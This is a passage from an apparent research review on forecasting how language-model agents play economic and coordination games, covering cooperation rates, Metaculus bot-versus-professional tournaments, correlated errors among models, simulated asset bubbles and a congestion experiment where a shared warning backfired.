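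But cooperation rates changed substantially across 200,000 decisions, often in opposite directions for different models. The scale also altered the effect of telling an agent that it was cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did the reverse. Someone who tested the two descriptions at only one scale could therefore predict the wrong effect at another.

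The effect of scale also depended strongly on the language of the prompt, which was English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. Some of this difference may come from a contradiction in the Chinese and Arabic prompts, which listed penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward. Either way, a forecaster can't assume that a sample collected in English will predict play in a translated version of the game.

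A new model version can make the whole sample obsolete. The safest course is to collect a new sample for each release, because cooperation rates changed so much between model generations in Affonso's experiments. Affonso designed the set of 38 games so that others could rerun it for this purpose. A model may also change without getting a new name. When Shadarevian and colleagues replayed some matches with corrected rules, the result between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra changed significantly, and they suggest that changes to the models since the first matches may be one reason.

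These problems resemble the shared error of a crowd. Asking a model the same question more often reduces random error, but not the bias introduced by the wording. Suppose the cooperation rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and we want to know the average rate over all reasonable wordings. Fifty answers to one prompt would typically miss that average by about 21 points, while five answers to each of ten prompts would miss it by about 9. For the same reason, it helps to sample several payoff scales and languages if the agent is likely to meet them.

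### A comparison with people

No published study seems to compare forecasts made from samples of an agent's own play with a human crowd's forecasts of the same language-model agents in the same games. Shapira and colleagues compared their method with a language model that made predictions from the agent's earlier games, but not with people.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) contains the nearest human comparison. People and machine methods predicted the moves of simple scripted agents in a grid world. Both saw the start of an agent's current run, but the people first saw three other runs by the same agent to help them understand the game. The researchers considered this fair because the machine methods had other advantages, such as extensive training. This difference shows how hard it is to give people and machines equal information. Scripted agents are also a poor guide to how language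 models behave.

A fair comparison would use fixed versions of many agents and draw the held-out games at random from a generator like Shadarevian and colleagues'. People and the statistical method would see the same 5 to 10 sample games from each agent. A second group of people would see only the rules and the agent's description, to show how much of the crowd's accuracy comes from the sample. Everyone would earn money for accuracy and state their probabilities privately, because people's own moves in the number game with ChatGPT and Claude revealed little about their forecasts.

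The researchers would choose the pooling method and the scoring rule before the games began. They would also score a simple forecast, that each agent will keep cooperating at the rate seen in its sample games, to check whether the crowd or the statistical method does better. The average of the crowd's and the statistical method's forecasts would be worth scoring too, because their errors may partly cancel.

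Such a test would need many agents, not just many decisions, because errors in forecasts about the same agent tend to be correlated. Suppose the method's Brier score is better than the crowd's by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across agents. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 50 agents. Shapira and colleagues' 91 student-built agents would be enough, but the five to seven models in many of these studies would be too few.

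Some of the held-out games should also include instructions that don't appear in the sample. If the sample has no instruction to exploit the opponent, a statistical method has no data on its effect, whereas most people would guess that it makes the agent defect more. They would have been right in Pal and colleagues' experiment, where that instruction made all five models defect almost all the time. Most people would probably be wrong about the change of payoff scale, expecting it to have no effect.

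## 2024 to 2026: AI models as forecasters, and the errors they share

Language models can also forecast, at far less cost than a panel of people. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues pooled twelve models' forecasts on 31 yes-or-no questions and compared the result with the pooled forecast of 925 people. They found no significant difference in accuracy, but with so few questions they could have missed a fairly large one. The models also leaned towards "yes", with an average forecast above 50% although only about half of the events happened.

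### Models against people in 2026

Those models are long out of date. In a tournament that ran from January to April 2026, Metaculus compared bots with ten professional forecasters, whom it had picked for their records on the site. A bot is a program that typically collects news about a question and uses one or more language models to turn it into a forecast. The bot team was the ten of 173 bots that did best on 198 questions the professionals didn't answer. Both teams answered another 99 questions, and on the yes-or-no questions each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

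To compare the teams on such a question, Metaculus uses the probability that each gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

The bots' average score was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That is roughly equivalent to giving an outcome a 69% chance when the professionals gave it 70%. In the second quarter of 2025 the average had been −20, equivalent to 57% against the professionals' 70%. The professionals may still be slightly better, but this result doesn't establish that they are.

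Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, a clearer lead than in the team scores. One possible reason is that the professionals could read each other's forecasts and comments before a question closed. Their individual forecasts may already have included much of what the group knew, so taking the median may have added less.

How well a bot compares with the open crowd depends on which forecasters are counted. In the site's open Spring 2026 Cup, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd among 1,130 people. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was in that group. The crowd's pooled forecast is harder to beat than most of the individual forecasters, and has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

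The two best bots did better together than the best did alone, but teams of two to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. Larger teams had to include weaker bots, and the bots were probably far from independent. The ten best-placed bot makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later version of GPT-5, and nine used GPT-5.4. The best open-source bot, which came 11th, included xAI's Grok because its forecasts correlated less with those of the other models.

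The questions were mostly about world events, such as Tesla's deliveries or how warm March would be. Even the examples involving AI companies were about a stock-market filing and a government decision. It is therefore only an inference that these bots would be good at forecasting what an AI player will do.

### Three models, one and a half forecasters

Spiro tested how similar different models' mistakes are by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models received each question's title and background but couldn't search for news. Their Brier scores were 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, while the human crowd scored 0.084 on the same questions.

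The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and about 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs, which gives the average of 0.77 mentioned earlier. Some of the questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the models may have remembered the answers. Leaving out 154 questions that all three got right with near certainty raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.78.

In the formula for the effective number of forecasters, three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as

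3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.18

Spiro gives about 1.3 instead, which is what the formula gives for an unlimited number of such models (1/0.77).

However, both figures probably understate how independent the models are. Spiro measured errors against what happened, not against the true chance of the event, which nobody knows. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical even though neither made a mistake.

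The crowd's Brier score of 0.084 puts a rough limit on how much this matters. If all of it came from the unpredictability of the events rather than the crowd's misjudgement, removing that amount from the models' errors would leave a correlation of about 0.53. Three models would then be equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters, and an unlimited number to about 1.9. The true figures are probably between these and the earlier ones. The correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds come from separate research on different questions, so the difference between models and people may also be smaller than it looks.

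All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Subtracting each model's average bias would lower their average Brier score from about 0.175 to only 0.162, because most of the error varies from question to question.

### Whether people pick up the models' bias

If many people consult a model before they forecast, the model's mistakes could carry over into the crowd's forecast. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

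The crowd tended to move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But it also moved towards the correct answers, as crowds usually do when more news comes in. After allowing for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. Spiro estimated that when the models' forecast was ten percentage points above the crowd's, the crowd moved up by 0.23 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.73.

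The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and it had no record of who had consulted a model. None of the three models existed in February 2023, so forecasters could have picked up the models' bias only if ChatGPT already had it. A stronger test would give randomly chosen forecasters access to a model.

The third part of the study compared biases across five subjects. Before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to be most biased on the same subjects as the models (correlation 0.87). Both overestimated the chance of technology events by about 25 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from what people had written.

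After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28 and the crowd's forecasts of technology events were about 8 points too low. This is weak evidence that people began to correct for the bias, because the 8-point figure comes from eight questions and the change in the correlation wasn't statistically significant. If the models learned their biases from people, adding them to a human crowd will cancel less of its error than adding forecasters with a different background would.

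### Calibrated alone, miscalibrated together

Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, argues that correlated models can give a biased average even if each one is calibrated. Wang assumes that the true chance of an event equals the average of all the models' beliefs, so to get the best Brier score, a model must account for what the other models probably believe as well as its own belief. Wang concludes that if the beliefs are positively correlated and the event is less likely than not, every model will report too low a probability.

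For *n* models with a correlation of *ρ* between their beliefs, and an event that happens with an average frequency of *μ*, the formula for the shortfall is

(*n* − 1)*ρ* / (2*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)) × (1 − 2*μ*)

Wang gives a proof of the formula for two models and conjectures that it holds for more. With five models, a correlation of 0.5 and an average frequency of 30%, the predicted shortfall is 2.7 percentage points.

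The simulations don't support this. The shortfall was 0.7 points in one set and 35.7 points in another. In the second set, it was still 35.3 points when the correlation was zero, where the formula predicts no shortfall. A reduction of 35.7 points is also larger than the average belief of 30%, so the reports would be negative unless the simulation cut them off at zero.

The reasoning also has a problem, because Wang's assumption lowers high reports and raises low ones without changing the average. When two models' beliefs average 30% and have a correlation of 0.5, the average report is also 30%. If one model's belief is 50%, the other's expected belief is about 40%, so the first model should report 45%. If the first model's belief is 10%, the other's expected belief is 20%, so the first should report 15%.

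The example also shows that the assumptions conflict. If a model is calibrated, events to which it assigns a 50% probability happen half the time, but here they happen 45% of the time. A calibrated model's belief can match the average belief in this way only if all the models have the same belief.

Wang also trained sets of five conventional prediction programs to detect network attacks and card fraud, using overlapping parts of the same data. The correlations between their predictions were 0.96 to 0.98, so any large shortfalls caused by correlation should have appeared here. But the combined predictions under the Brier rule were off by only 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points on average.

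The title's claim can still be true for a different reason. When forecasters each hold separate evidence, their average is too cautious, which is why people extremise it. But this problem should be small for models that nearly always agree, and if their average is wrong, it is more likely because all of them are wrong.

### Shared error in a simulated market

In an experiment by Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, language models forecast a price that their own forecasts determined. Six agents predicted the price of an asset in each of 50 periods and earned more for smaller errors. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate was 5%, so its fundamental value was 3/0.05, or 60. The market price was

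price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts a rise, the price rises, and a bubble can form.

Saxena and colleagues split the agents' average squared error into a common part, the squared error of their average forecast, and an individual part, the spread of their forecasts around that average. Averaging removes only the individual part. This report used the same identity earlier to explain why averaging works.

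The researchers first tested 15 models, filling each market with six copies of one model. Five models formed bubbles, with squared errors 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as in the markets without bubbles. The common part of the error was larger than the individual part for four of the five (OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and o3), as it was for people in the original version of the experiment. For o3-mini, the individual part was larger.

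Most of the other ten models made small errors, which mainly differed between copies of the same model. The clearest exception was Gemini 3 Flash, whose copies always forecast exactly 60, which was correct.

The researchers then ran 50 markets with six different models in each. The error the agents had in common made up 41% of their average squared error, so averaging their forecasts removed the other 59%. In the bubble markets made up of copies of a single model, averaging would have removed less than half of the error, except in o3-mini's.

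Using different models therefore helped, but it didn't make the errors independent. Only two of the six models formed bubbles on their own, but bubbles formed in about half of the mixed markets. The other four models raised their forecasts in response to the rising price. Their forecasts converged much as the Zurich students' estimates did, though in the market this also changed the price they were forecasting.

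### When models predict models

Each agent in this market has to predict the other agents' forecasts. Suppose five agents forecast 500 and the sixth gives the textbook answer, the fundamental value of 60. The average forecast is then about 427 and the price about 409, so the sixth agent's forecast is far too low.

Saxena and colleagues tested this situation by putting one Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini both began at 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini's explanations show that it worked out how the others were forecasting and based its own forecast on that. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents around it. GPT-5 Mini switched more gradually and earned 320, compared with 406 for the Qwen agents in its group. Even Gemini was far from accurate, since the maximum was 1,300.

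Gemini's training may also have helped it. It sometimes mentioned the price formula, which the instructions didn't include, and when asked directly, it could identify the 2008 study the experiment was based on. A forecaster that has read about a game tends to predict it better, but its success there is weak evidence of how well it would predict a new one.

The market is the closest thing to a direct test. No published study seems to have collected several models' probabilities for language-model players' choices, pooled them and scored the result. There are reasons to expect either success or failure from such a pool.

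Models learn from similar text and may share habits, so one model's own choice could help predict another's. The six copies of Gemini 3 Flash predicted each other perfectly because they all did the same calculation. In Shapira and colleagues' bargaining games, a small language model's internal state helped predict players built on a different model.

But similar training can also lead all the models to make the same errors in predicting how AI behaves. Their training text may describe AI players as perfectly rational, or describe older models. Adding more models to the pool would then do little to correct the forecast. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression in the simulated nuclear crises, but there is no record of whether other models would have made the same mistake about the same opponents.

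Researchers could separate the two effects by having each of several models forecast the choices of all the others and of a copy of itself. If shared habits help, a model should predict its copy better than it predicts another company's model. If a shared misconception makes forecasts worse, the forecasters' errors about any one player should be strongly correlated. People should also forecast the same choices, to show whether they share the misconception.

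### A warning that defeated itself

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which a forecast changed the behaviour it described. In each run, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of agents on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip.

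Each day, all the agents received the same message, or none. The warning in the last row said that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch to the recommended road, which might then become congested. These are the results after the first few rounds:

| Message | Agents choosing the road that was less crowded the day before | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
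| Both roads' travel times | 69% | 71 minutes |
| Name of the less crowded road | 54% | 64 minutes |
| Name of the less crowded road, with the warning | 4% | 95 minutes |

The warning turned out to be false because nearly every agent avoided the recommended road, expecting it to be crowded. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the trip on the crowded road took about 95 minutes. An agent could have cut this to 26 minutes by changing roads if no other agent switched. Few agents switched, and all ten groups were still stuck when the researchers ended the experiment after 100 rounds.

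In one run, 89% of the agents' explanations mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. The other drivers were copies of the same model, and almost none switched. If the explanations reflect how the agents chose, the model predicted its own copies badly, despite daily evidence that it was wrong. But every prompt, even those without a warning, contained an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this reasoning.

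Anyone who had measured the agents' behaviour without the warning would have forecast that about half would follow the recommendation, and that would have been nearly right until the agents received the warning.

The warning had a similar but weaker effect on other models. It reduced how often Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the recommendation from 26% to 13%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 24% to 13%. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before answering, it followed the recommendation 21% to 26% of the time despite the warning, and no group became stuck. But more reasoning doesn't reliably prevent avoidance. With its default reasoning, GPT-6 Luna avoided the recommended road about 95% of the time even without the warning.

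Ezaki and colleagues also tested 240 people in groups of 20. Half of the groups saw the two travel times and half saw the recommendation with the warning. In both cases, people chose the previously less crowded road 51% of the time on average, and their average travel time was about 62 minutes. Some people nearly always took that road and others nearly always avoided it, so their choices balanced out. In matching groups of 20 agents that received the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road less than 10% of the time, compared with 11 of the 120 people who received it.

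Whether players reason alike matters to anyone who wants to publish a forecast that stays right after the players read it. Suppose a forecaster announces what share of drivers will take Route B. If all the drivers reason alike, everyone takes Route B when the announced share is below 50%, and nobody does when it is above. An announcement of 45% then leads to 100%, and one of 55% leads to zero. If the drivers differ so that the share taking Route B falls steadily from 100% to zero as the announced share rises from zero to 100%, an announcement of 45% leads to 55%, and an announcement of 50% comes true.

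Giving the agents different information partly made up for their similarity. When 5 of the 20 agents received the warning and the rest received the travel times, the average journey took 65 minutes. It took 71 minutes when all the agents received the travel times and 95 minutes when they all received the warning.

In a further experiment, people and GPT-5.4 mini agents shared the roads in groups of 20, and everyone received the warning:

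| Agents in the group | People following the recommendation | People's average travel time | Agents' average travel time | People's average guess of the share of AI players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (25%) | 65% | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 63% |
| 10 (50%) | 83% | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 67% |
| 15 (75%) | 91% | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 69% |

People learned to take the road that the agents avoided, and with 15 agents in the group, people's journeys took little more than half as long as the agents'. They were much worse at estimating the share of agents in the group. Their first average guess was 63%, when the actual share was 25%. Because more than 100 people's answers were averaged, nearly all of the 38-point miss was shared error.
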